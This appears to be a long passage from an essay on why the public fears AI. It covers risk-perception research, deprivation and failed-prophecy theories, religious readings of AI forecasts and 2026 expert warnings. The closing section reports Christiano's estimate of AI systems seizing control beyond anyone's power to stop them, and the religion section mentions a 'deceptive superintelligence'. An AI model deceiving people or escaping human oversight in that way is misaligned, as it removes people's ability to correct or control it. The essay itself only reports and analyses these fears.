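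In 1994 the psychologists Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this pattern to whether people liked the technology. Those who liked it tended to call it both safe and useful, and those who disliked it tended to call it risky and not very useful. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) used the term "affect heuristic" for the shortcut of judging both by affect, psychologists' word for a feeling that something is good or bad. When someone asks how risky nuclear power is, consulting that feeling is easier than weighing up accident statistics. People use the same feeling to judge the benefits, so those who rate one high tend to rate the other low.

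People might instead reach both answers by careful reasoning, so Finucane and colleagues tested what happened when people had little time to reason. They asked 54 psychology students in Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 technologies and activities. About half had roughly five seconds for each rating, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The average correlation between risk and benefit ratings was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlations were −0.71 and 0.07. The sample was very small, but people who hurry through an opinion poll may be relying on their feelings in the same way.

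In a second experiment, Finucane and colleagues asked 213 students at the University of Oregon to rate the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rate them again. Depending on the group, the passages described high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits, but never both risks and benefits, so a purely analytical reader had no reason to change the other rating. But a passage about nuclear power's good safety record lowered its average risk rating from 7.48 to 6.61 and also raised its average benefit rating from 5.25 to 6.02.

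Individual students' ratings were less predictable than the averages. The passages moved the rating they were meant to move only half the time. When they did, the other rating moved in the predicted direction in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved in the opposite direction in 23%.

### Learning that a technology is less useful

The broken-promise explanation depends mainly on the results for students who learned that a technology's benefits were low. If the affect heuristic works as described, they should have seen more risk. They did for natural gas, but not for nuclear power or food preservatives.

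Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Overall, ratings of risk and benefit still moved in opposite directions. Across the 12 combinations of passage and technology, changes in the two ratings correlated at −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. But the low-benefit passages again did not have the predicted effect.

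| What the passage described | Predicted effect on the other rating | Average change on a ten-point scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High risk | Lower benefit | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Higher benefit | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Lower risk | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Higher risk | −0.14 |

People who read the low-benefit passages thought much less of the benefits afterward, but they saw no more danger than before. Efendic and colleagues suggest that information about benefits may evoke weaker feelings than information about risks, or that people know useless technologies are rarely very dangerous. They also note that neither experiment shows that feelings cause the inverse pattern, since more deliberate reasoning could also produce it.

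The passages were mild, though. In the one about natural gas, people read that gas can't replace electricity for lighting or running motors, but not that anyone had lied. The experiment suggests that a shortfall alone doesn't make a technology seem dangerous, but a shortfall that makes people feel cheated still might. If so, the broken-promises explanation relies heavily on distrust.

The largest effect in the table was that learning a technology was risky lowered its benefit rating by a full point. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone may therefore think less of its benefits and tell a pollster that it has been a disappointment. A survey would then find disappointment and fear in the same people, even though the fear came first.

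The tendency to see more risk where one sees less benefit is fairly robust. *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception* (Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues, 2020) found it in areas ranging from health to finance, whether people judged risk and benefit together or separately. Its strength was related to cognitive reflection, the ability to question a first intuitive answer.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

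How people feel about a technology also depends on the kind of harm it could do. In a classic questionnaire study, 175 people rated 90 hazards, from bicycles and hair dyes to nuclear power plants, on 18 characteristics. Slovic and his colleagues found that two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity, accounted for most of the differences between the hazards' ratings.

People dread a hazard when it seems uncontrollable, when it could kill many people at once, and when some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. A hazard is unfamiliar when the danger is new, invisible or delayed and scientists don't understand it well. In Slovic's 1987 summary of this research, nuclear weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread, and dread predicted the public's risk ratings better than unfamiliarity did.

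How AI rates on dread and familiarity depends on which AI people have in mind. A chatbot that drafts emails is familiar and not very frightening. A future system that escaped human control would probably rate close to nuclear weapons on dread. It would be even less familiar than they are, because it doesn't exist yet and specialists disagree about how it would behave. Poll questions about extinction refer to the future system, so people can give a frightened answer whatever they feel about the chatbot.

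If broken promises make people fear AI, the most plausible reason is that they make it seem unfair. People dread hazards more when the risks and benefits are unfairly divided, so someone who thinks billionaires get the rewards of AI while everybody shares the danger should find it more frightening. A product that works badly for everyone doesn't create that kind of unfairness.

The evidence doesn't fit very well with the idea that people fear AI partly because it is unfamiliar, and so should fear it less as they get used to it. YouGov found in 2023 that frequent users were more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. *The social anatomy of AI anxiety* (Uğur and Dursun, 2025) surveyed 1,151 adults in 2024 and found slightly more general anxiety about AI among people who used it. Using AI may make the current product familiar but also show people how quickly it is changing.

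### Losing and regaining trust

Most people can't inspect a nuclear reactor or an AI model, so how dangerous they think it is depends partly on whether they trust the people in charge. Slovic argued in 1993 that such trust is easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news events would affect their trust in the managers of a local nuclear power plant. Bad news reduced trust much more than good news increased it. The only good news with a large effect was that a board of local residents and environmentalists had gained the legal power to shut the plant down.

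If trust in AI companies works the same way, one broken promise could reduce it more than several kept promises could restore it. Curing a disease might then calm people less than Amodei hopes. This would also make the broken-promise explanation harder to test, because its defenders could attribute any remaining fear to old disappointments.

People's existing beliefs may account for part of the asymmetry. In 2004 Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon published a similar study of genetically modified food, with 396 people in Britain. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with clear views for or against the food mostly interpreted events to fit those views, while people with intermediate views were still affected more by bad news. This suggests that a failed promise would do the most damage among people who were undecided about AI. Comparing the effects of good and bad news fairly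 is also hard, because there's no obvious way to decide how much good news is equivalent to a particular piece of bad news.

Trust may also matter less than Slovic's results suggest. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg argued in 2001 that trust is only weakly related to perceived risk, and that people worry more about effects that science hasn't discovered yet. Someone who considers Anthropic's researchers honest might fear AI more as a result, because those researchers admit that they don't fully understand their own models.

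### Studies of attitudes to AI

People who see more benefit in AI also tend to see less risk in it. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts short descriptions of things AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or coming to see humans as a threat. Each person rated 15 descriptions drawn at random from a list of 71. The tendency to see less risk where they saw more benefit was stronger among the public, with a correlation of −0.64, than among the experts, with a correlation of −0.30.

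These correlations may be somewhat too strong. A person who happened to be shown several alarming descriptions would rate AI as riskier and less useful than a person shown cheerful ones, even if they had the same opinions. The relation can be much weaker in other areas. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic* reports correlations of −0.15 for illegally sharing music and −0.20 for e-books.

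A person's view of AI may also come from their view of technology in general. *Conditional Values* (2026) compares predictors of attitudes to AI in many countries and finds that belief in the benefits of science and technology is the best one. But leaving that belief out lowered the accuracy of the predictions by only about 0.02, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The study also predicted only general attitudes to AI, from which we can infer little about whether a person expects extinction.

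In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) tested whether people trust advances in AI less than other scientific advances. In March and April 2024 they randomly assigned 1,491 American adults to read three short extracts about advances in AI or three about advances that didn't involve AI. After each extract, people rated how much they trusted the advance, how well they understood it, whether it could benefit humanity, and how afraid and excited it made them.

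| Field | AI extract | Other extract | Trust gap, in standard deviations | Share of gap explained by the four reactions | Most important reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 | 46% | More fear |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer | An mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 | 90% | Less excitement |
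| Dating | Companion chatbots such as Replika | The brain chemistry of romantic love | 1.22 | 64% | Less perceived benefit |

The result for dating fits the idea that people distrust AI when they see little benefit in it. In Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements*, Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that AI can feel unnatural or unsettling in an area this personal.

But the extracts differed in more than whether they involved AI. For language and dating, one group read about a product and the other about a discovery in human biology or psychology. People have little reason to distrust a finding such as that babies learn from rhythm. Medicine was the only topic where both groups read about a new way of dealing with cancer, and it had the smallest gap. This was the fairest of the three comparisons, and it suggests that people trusted AI only a little less than other new technology.

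The experiment also doesn't show that distrust makes AI seem dangerous. Nikolova and Angrisani treated fear as a possible cause of distrust, whereas in the broken-promise chain distrust leads to fear. They measured people's reactions and didn't randomly assign them, so the influence could run in either direction.

Personality may affect both trust and fear. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023 for *P(doom) versus AI optimism*. People who were agreeable, familiar with technology and confident in their social abilities had more favourable views of AI's large-scale impact. Lonelier people and those higher in neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, had less favourable views. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most participants disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI will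 take over the world".

These statements measure worry rather than probability, although Guingrich and Graziano called such views p(doom). Another of them, "I worry that AI is very bad", needn't refer to a catastrophe. The findings on personality still matter for the broken-promise explanation, because temperament could produce both disappointment and fear. A survey could rule that out only if it also measured temperament.

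### Multiplying the links

Nikolova and Angrisani calculated how much each reaction contributed by multiplying two effects. For the language extracts, they multiplied the effect of reading about AI on fear by the effect of fear on trust, which gave a fall in trust of 0.12 standard deviations, out of a total gap of 0.75. The same method can show how strong the whole broken-promise chain would be.

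Here is an example with invented numbers. Each number is how many standard deviations an attitude changes when the previous attitude rises by one standard deviation.

- Feeling short-changed increases distrust by 0.4.
- Distrust increases perceived danger by 0.3.
- Perceived danger increases the expectation of catastrophe by 0.3.

The overall effect is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.036. If people's p(doom) estimates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, someone one standard deviation more disappointed than average would give an estimate about 0.7 points higher, such as 10.7% instead of 10%. A study would need about 6,000 respondents for an 80% chance of detecting this effect.

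However, an average can hide a strong effect in a small group. Suppose every link had a strength of 0.8 for one person in ten and zero for everyone else. The end-to-end effect would be about 0.51 in the first group but about 0.05 across the population. Broken promises could then explain some people's fears very well but explain little of the results of a national poll.

### Why disappointment may reduce fear

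Disappointment can also make people less afraid, if it convinces them that AI is too weak to be dangerous. *Are the robots taking over?* (Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain, 2024) argues that fears of an AI takeover come partly from exaggerated accounts of what AI can do. If this is right, seeing AI fail should reduce those fears.

The German survey offers some support. Members of the public who thought the developments were more likely within ten years also tended to see more risk, with a correlation of 0.21. If the relation is causal, a person who has lost faith in AI's progress should think those developments less likely and see less risk.

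The result could reverse if, in the invented example, each standard deviation of disappointment also reduced a person's belief in AI's power by 0.3, and each standard deviation of that belief increased the expectation of catastrophe by 0.3. This path would have an effect of −0.09. Adding the 0.036 from distrust gives −0.054, so disappointment would on balance make people slightly less likely to expect a catastrophe, even though the distrust it caused would still increase that expectation.

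Which effect is larger probably depends on whether people are disappointed because AI failed or because it benefited somebody else. Unreliable AI can be dangerous too, but it could cause a catastrophe only if it controlled something like weapons or a power grid. People who have seen AI fail have a good reason to oppose giving it that control.

### From danger to extinction

Even if distrust makes AI seem more dangerous, the affect heuristic doesn't predict which dangers people will worry about. A bad feeling about AI could increase worry about scams, surveillance or unemployment just as easily as worry about extinction. Uğur and Dursun found that fear of AI acting on its own or dominating humans was a separate dimension from worry about jobs, discomfort with using AI and general anxiety about it. These fears can still rise together, but a person can be very anxious about AI without expecting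 machines to take over.

People also need some idea of how AI could cause extinction before they expect it. A disappointing chatbot doesn't provide one, so they must get it from somewhere else, such as a film, a religious tradition or a researcher's warning. Disappointment might make them more willing to believe the idea, but the broken-promise explanation gives disappointment a larger role than that.

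The affect heuristic is least useful for explaining people who expect AI both to cure diseases and to destroy humanity, as some respondents in the Yahoo poll must have. If they were relying on one overall feeling about AI, expecting so much good from it should make them expect less harm. They may instead be judging how powerful AI is. Judging AI by its power may also be partly why perceived risk and benefit were less strongly correlated among Brauner and colleagues' experts than among the public. If a company kept a promise to cure cancer with AI, people who think this way could become more afraid, because the cure would be evidence that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous.

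## When disappointment turns into belief in the end of the world

A person can think AI is dangerous without expecting history to end soon. Sociologists and anthropologists have long studied, mostly in religious groups, how people come to expect such an end, and one of their best-known theories is that the expectation begins with disappointment. If that theory holds for AI, it would support the last step of the broken-promise explanation.

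### Deprivation and the hope of a new world

Generations of scholars explained religious sects and cults by the deprivation of their members, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Deprivation Theory*. In a 1962 essay (cited in EBSCO's *Relative deprivation theory*), the anthropologist David Aberle applied relative deprivation, the sense of having less than one expected, to millenarian movements. He counted only expectations that people consider legitimate, so someone who would just like to be rich is not deprived in this sense. People can feel deprived when they compare their lives with their past, with other people's lives, or with the future they foresee. Scholars have used the theory to explain the cargo cults of the South Pacific, whose members saw foreigners' goods and expected to receive their own by supernatural means.

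Other scholars studied who joins millenarian movements and what events lead to them. The historian Norman Cohn found that those in medieval Europe drew heavily on uprooted people, such as landless peasants and casual workers in growing towns, who had lost the support of a village or never had the protection of a guild. Settled peasants could be just as poor but had a recognised place in society. The political scientist Michael Barkun emphasised disaster, though he thought one was rarely enough. In his account, people needed to suffer several disasters, live in a fairly isolated and uniform community, already know some millenarian ideas, and have a leader who could use those ideas to explain what had happened.

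Few of the people who expect an AI catastrophe resemble Cohn's landless peasants, and the AI researchers among them are often very well paid. But in 1964 the sociologist Charles Glock distinguished economic, social, bodily, ethical and psychic deprivation, so a rich engineer could still count as deprived if he lacked meaning. The problem is that nearly everyone lacks something on Glock's list. If any kind of deprivation is enough, it is hard to imagine a believer who would be evidence against the theory.

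The theory also depends on what the movement offers. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, sects and cults attracted less privileged people partly by compensating them for their lack of success. A sect can promise that the last will be first, but extinction compensates nobody, so deprivation theory seems better suited to people who expect AI to abolish illness, work and death. A sick person with no treatment has reason to hope that AI will change everything soon, but much less reason to want to believe that it will kill everyone.

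### Gurr's measure of deprivation

In *Why Men Rebel* (1970), the political scientist Ted Gurr used relative deprivation to explain political violence. He expressed it as a shortfall relative to expectation:

deprivation = (expected − attainable) ÷ expected

This has the same form as the promise gap, but its terms are broader. "Expected" means what people believe they are entitled to, whoever led them to believe it. "Attainable" means what they think they can get and keep, so the shortfall can include a loss that hasn't happened yet.

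Gurr described three ways the shortfall can develop. In the invented examples below, each person's expected and attainable levels both start at 10.

| Pattern | Example | Expected | Attainable | Deprivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decremental: people can get less than before | An illustrator loses clients to AI | 10 | 6 | 40% |
| Aspirational: people expect more but can't get it | An office worker hears that AI will shorten the working week, and it doesn't | 15 | 10 | 33% |
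| Progressive: life improves for years, then stalls or gets worse while expectations keep rising | A worker grew up with rising wages, which have since fallen back | 20 | 12 | 40% |

Only the office worker's disappointment requires a promise about AI. The illustrator has lost something they already had, and the third worker's disappointment could be much older than the AI industry. A survey showing that deprived people are more afraid of AI would therefore be only weak evidence for the broken-promise explanation, unless the researchers also asked what had deprived them.

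The theory has a mixed record even on political violence. *Relative Deprivation and Ghetto Riots*, a test of Gurr's theory on the American riots of the 1960s, reports strong evidence against it. Looking back forty years later in *Why Men Rebel Redux*, Gurr still thought analysis should start from people's grievances, but in his later work he had preferred the terms "grievances" and "sense of injustice". Those terms also fit AI better, since people seem to dread a technology more when others get the benefits than when it simply disappoints.

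### Why so few deprived people join

Deprivation is common, but millenarian movements are rare. Even the study guide CliffsNotes includes the objection that people often feel deprived without acting, or act without feeling deprived.

Suppose that 300,000 people in a city of a million feel deprived, and that 300 of them, and nobody else, join a group that expects the end of the world. Then 99.9% of the people who feel deprived have not joined. Deprivation could therefore be necessary for joining and still be almost useless for predicting who will join.

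Something besides deprivation must determine who joins. The *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* calls deprivation theory's neglect of social networks a serious defect, because people often join a group through someone they know. They also need to have come across the relevant ideas, as Barkun saw, and they may need to believe that they can escape their situation. *Relative Deprivation* cites Alexis de Tocqueville's observation that people patiently endure evils that seem inevitable but find them intolerable once someone suggests a way out. This could help explain why some Americans campaign to pause AI while people who think no one can stop it try to adapt.

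Most members of the public who expect an AI catastrophe haven't joined a movement. The classic theories explain why people abandon their jobs or follow a prophet, which demands far more than telling a pollster that extinction is likely. Hearing the idea from a credible person may be enough to prompt that answer. The theories could apply more directly to committed activists, but activists also tend to know one another and to have read the arguments, so the rival explanations apply to them too.

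### When a prophecy fails

If people believed in a technological paradise and it failed to arrive, they might react like a religious group whose prophecy has failed. The most famous study of such a group is *When Prophecy Fails*, which the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had told her a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither the saucers nor the flood arrived. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that God had spared the world because her group had spread so much light.

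Festinger and his colleagues claimed that committed believers who had one another's support became more convinced after their prophecy failed, and that a group which had mostly shunned converts began to seek them. They attributed the change to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with the facts. Winning converts would reduce this discomfort, because a belief feels more plausible when others share it.

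*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) compares the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with magazines of the time, and disputes nearly all of this. The group was seeking converts well before the flood was due. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers in August 1954. *When Prophecy Fails* says that apparently none of them published it, but a magazine did in September. The researchers' notes from before the prophecy failed describe a "vigorous attempt to sell" it to five teenage boys.

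The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Riecken, whom the members revered as "Brother Henry", criticised Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. She wrote the message about the spared world only after he came back and said his doubts were gone. Another observer faked psychic messages. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the researchers and their paid observers made up about a third of the group.

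The group soon dissolved. In an interview published in 1955, Martin said she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers, but Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled. Earlier studies of other groups had also generally not reproduced Festinger's result. A failed prediction made a Baha'i group smaller and less enthusiastic, for instance, and studies of Jehovah's Witnesses found that such failures made recruitment harder.

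Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs interviewed by The Debrief, thinks Kelly focuses too narrowly on recruitment. He points out that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prediction failed, and he doesn't think the study's flaws weaken the general idea of cognitive dissonance much. Kelly and Gulyas each seem partly right, since Martin dropped the date and the flood but kept believing in the aliens. Her words in 1955 also read more like a reinterpretation than an admission of error, so Kelly's word "recanted" is a little strong.

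In Festinger's account, disappointed believers hold on to their original hope, and in Kelly's they give it up. Which account is right matters little for explaining fear of AI, because neither describes believers starting to fear what they had hoped for. Someone who expected AI to bring abundance and was disappointed should therefore insist that abundance is still coming or lose interest. The broken-promise explanation needs a further mechanism, such as distrust, to show why they would expect extinction instead, and the research on failed prophecy doesn't supply one.

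Kelly also reports that many of Martin's followers already believed in UFOs, psychic messages and a coming new age, and that the Laugheads held broadly similar beliefs before they met her. This fits the view that people join such groups through social networks and because the ideas are familiar. Charles Laughead did suffer a large loss when his university dismissed him for promoting the prophecy, but in his case the belief came before the deprivation.

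### Four comparisons between AI and religion

Several scholars have compared expectations about AI with religious ones directly. What they observed is often less disputable than what they concluded from it.

Geraci based his account of "apocalyptic AI" on popular science books by robotics and AI researchers, including Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. He observed that these researchers promised an escape from the limits of the body into a perfected world of machines, and he interpreted this as combining Jewish and Christian apocalyptic categories with scientific predictions. His definition, quoted in *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026), has four parts: a view of the world as divided in two, a feeling of alienation, a radically new world that ends the division, and purified bodies for the people who live there.

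In both the promise of paradise and the threat of extinction, machines overtake human intelligence, the familiar world ends and nothing can reverse the change. But a forecast of extinction lacks the new world and purified bodies that make up half of Geraci's definition. He was mostly describing optimists, and Lagerkvist and colleagues themselves contrast his definition with the more recent mood of doom.

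The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped found the study of risks to human survival, provides a stronger link between disappointment and belief in the end of the world. According to *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), his 2002 definition of existential risk includes failing to reach technological maturity or to spread beyond Earth. By that definition, losing the promised future is itself a catastrophe, even if everybody lives, so someone who accepts the definition could treat a broken promise as the disaster. Most people who tell a pollster that AI might destroy humanity presumably just mean that it might kill everyone.

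The anthropologist Beth Singler spent time with believers of both kinds. In 2016 she attended a two-day conference of about 60 people in Britain, many of them transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome suffering, ageing and death. One speaker described an urgent duty to end suffering and criticised academics who only write articles. Singler also read discussions on LessWrong, the rationality website that Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member argued there that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible but hadn't helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned the topic and said the post had caused some readers "actual psychological damage".

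These are direct observations of what people said and did, which makes them the best evidence in this group. Singler interprets both the hope and the despair as responses to anxiety, patterned on older religious stories. The punishing superintelligence closely resembles a vengeful god, and some LessWrong members said so. But the idea came from one member's thought experiment, and the site's founder suppressed it, so it is a poor guide to why people expect extinction. The fieldwork also took place before chatbots made AI part of ordinary life.

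Lagerkvist and colleagues closely read the posts, books and interviews of people they call AI prophets, such as Altman, Musk, Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They found predictions of both doom and salvation, sometimes from the same person. They interpret these as re-enactments of biblical prophecy, though none of the speakers makes that connection. In their view, a shared memory of the biblical prophets influences the speakers without anyone noticing.

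Their method was almost certain to find apocalyptic language, because they searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times". They say they weren't trying to cover everything. A bigger problem is that almost any behaviour seems to confirm their interpretation. When Altman says "we'll see in the coming years" about competition for Google's search engine, they treat him as a seer, although they admit that the phrase may sound commonplace. When Harari denies being a prophet, they point out that the biblical prophet Amos denied it too. If both claiming and denying the role count as signs of prophecy, nothing Harari could say would count against their interpretation.

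Thelot, whose six-stage millenarian plot draws on books and essays, also compares AI forecasts with the Book of Revelation. In this comparison, a deceptive superintelligence is the Antichrist, mass unemployment is the tribulation, and a few engineers have the power to save or damn. Anyone can check these resemblances, but Thelot offers no evidence about anyone's state of mind to support the interpretation that they express buried anxieties.

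### The religion argument, premise by premise

Thelot's argument that the warnings matter less for policy can be set out in four steps:

1. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe have the same form as religious prophecies of the end.
2. They have this form because they come from the same source, such as inherited stories or a need for meaning.
3. Beliefs from that source don't depend on evidence.
4. The forecasts therefore deserve little weight.

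The first premise is about half true. Thelot's six stages combine the beliefs of two camps. The belief that the body is imperfect and the belief in a future utopia come mostly from enthusiasts such as Kurzweil, while the belief in a threat to survival comes from people who fear AI.

Some people both hope for great benefits from AI and warn that it could end in catastrophe. In February 2022 Altman wrote that humanity could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in May 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this mixture to biblical prophecy, in which good and bad news often come together. But the mixture need not come from prophecy, because people talk this way about anything powerful that could turn out well or badly, as when a surgeon says that an operation could cure or kill the patient.

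The second premise is the weakest. Two things can have the same form without having the same cause, and most serious warnings resemble Thelot's pattern, in which someone forecasts a danger, describes the suffering it will bring, and says what people must do to be safe. Thelot's example of a secular rescue is scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. Astronomers who correctly warned that an asteroid was on course for Earth would be telling the same story.

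A warning's resemblance to apocalyptic belief is only weak evidence that it is mistaken. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of warnings about new technologies are correct, and that the apocalyptic pattern appears in 80% of the correct warnings and 90% of the mistaken ones. Out of 1,000 warnings, 80 correct ones and 810 mistaken ones would have the pattern. The chance that a warning with the pattern is correct would then be 80 ÷ 890, or about 9%, down from 10% for all warnings. The resemblance would be strong evidence that a warning was mistaken only if correct warnings rarely had the pattern.

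Researchers could test the second premise directly. If religious upbringing supplies the template, people raised in religious families should expect an AI catastrophe more often than others who have read the same arguments. LessWrong would be a convenient place to look, because in its 2016 survey about 84% of those who answered held no religious views, but only 30% came from families without a religious background. If people from religious and nonreligious families were equally likely to expect catastrophe, that would count against upbringing as the source, but it wouldn't rule out the kind of culture-wide memory that Lagerkvist and colleagues describe.

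Many people who expect a catastrophe give explicit arguments for it and change their estimates, which counts against the third premise. In 2023 Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his view on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. Lagerkvist and colleagues describe this as a flame of insight, which makes it sound like a religious conversion, but scientists should also change their minds about technical questions after seeing new systems. The typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, while people who await the Second Coming don't usually describe it as a small probability.

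Jehovah's Witnesses have revised their forecasts several times, so revision alone doesn't make a forecast scientific. We learn more from what happens when a forecast comes due. Yudkowsky usually declines to give dates, but when The Guardian pressed him in early 2024, he said that humanity's remaining time looked more like five years than fifty, and could be two or ten. If there has been no catastrophe by the end of 2034, he should become less confident or explain exactly what he got wrong. If Festinger's theory is right, he and his supporters will instead become more certain.

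When Singler suggested to people at the transhumanist conference that their search for an ultimate moral truth sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it. Defenders of transhumanism also point to its supporters' scientific and philosophical training. Neither reply is very good, because people can be wrong about their own motives and plenty of scientists are religious. The title of an old Yudkowsky essay, "Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence", is a better general answer, since it amounts to a warning against the genetic fallacy.

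Grba describes the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence transforms life beyond recognition, as a fusion of religion and love of technology. But he also argues that Bostrom never explains how a superintelligence would arise, and that nothing suggests a program built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its purpose. People can judge whether these objections are right without knowing anything about religion.

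A weaker version of the religion argument is more plausible. A familiar plot makes an idea easier to remember and repeat, so the Book of Revelation, or a film that borrows from it, may help determine which AI forecasts the public hears about. It could also push forecasts towards utopia or extinction and away from mixed outcomes. The plot would give people a picture of the end, which a disappointing chatbot can't, and it could do so even if nobody had been disappointed.

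### A company's promise or the promise of progress

Fear of AI might stem from broken promises that AI companies didn't make. Lagerkvist and colleagues argue that AI optimists promised to fulfil the whole modern dream of progress and salvation through technology. They quote Altman, who wrote in 2017 that "We have lost our collective sense of optimism about the future" and that technology should restore it by creating abundance. He was describing a disappointment that already existed nearly six years before OpenAI made its best-known promises. On this view, AI companies have inherited older promises, and people who grew up expecting flying cars or steadily rising wages may be judging AI by those.

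Thelot raises a related worry about who would get into the new paradise. The visions of uploading minds and leaving the planet seem to Thelot to be meant for a rich elite, in a future that resembles a gated city. This is close to the grievance most likely to make AI seem threatening, that the promise comes true for somebody else. People shut out of paradise would suffer a serious injustice, but they would still be alive. Only an extreme form of exclusion, such as a small group taking permanent control of everyone else, would come close to a catastrophe.

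The two kinds of disappointment should have different effects. If people fear AI because they are disappointed in AI companies, the fear should grow after those companies miss their targets, and it should mostly concern AI. If they fear it because they are disappointed in progress generally, they should have been pessimistic before the AI boom, and they should also be more afraid of other products of science, such as engineered viruses. A scale like Billet's, which measures beliefs about the end of the world in general, could help distinguish these explanations.

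An even better test would be an experiment that randomly assigned people to read about an AI company that missed its own deadline, decades of disappointing wage growth, or something unrelated, and then asked how likely AI and engineered viruses each are to destroy humanity by 2100. If only the text about the missed deadline raised estimates for AI, and it didn't raise those for viruses, that would suggest the cause is disappointment with AI companies. If the text about wages raised both estimates, that would suggest the cause is disappointment with progress in general. If neither text had any effect, that would cast doubt on the last step of the broken-promise explanation, although a single short text might be too weak to reproduce years of disappointment.

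YouGov's polls are slight evidence of a general fear, since Americans were almost as concerned about the end of the human race when the question named no cause, or only "a technology", as when it named AI. But that doesn't show people feel let down by progress. Most Americans are pleased with computers and the internet, and people can be satisfied with the technology they have and still fear what comes next.

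## Warnings, arguments and incidents as a source of the expectation

People who are happy with today's technology may still fear future technology because others have given them reasons to. In September 2026, some of the most widely read of these reasons came from inside an AI company.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on the stage of training in which a model first learns from large amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

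According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

The next day Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with him. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance at more than 10% within a decade, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, *I Agree With Jacob*, 2026). He also published a plan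 to keep building.

American politicians from both parties reacted within two days. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, said the companies were in a "blind race to build a death machine first", Axios reported. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who had already proposed banning superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators. Even Ted Cruz, a Republican who had argued loudly for beating China in AI, said the technology needed guardrails. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

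In November, Hinton hosted a series of public lectures in Toronto by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback who had just joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening claim that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge of what happens on Earth and nobody could stop them. That would be a catastrophe even if everyone survived, though he thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

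On a podcast the following week, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A steady 10% a year would add up to about 27% over three years, while a coin flip (50%) over the same period would require about 21% a year. The two statements are consistent because he also said next year's risk would be well above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

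Disappointment doesn't seem to have contributed to Christiano's change of mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he had long believed AI would advance fairly gradually and people would make it safe. He changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. Hinton also became more worried when he realised that general AI, which he had thought was decades away, might arrive sooner.

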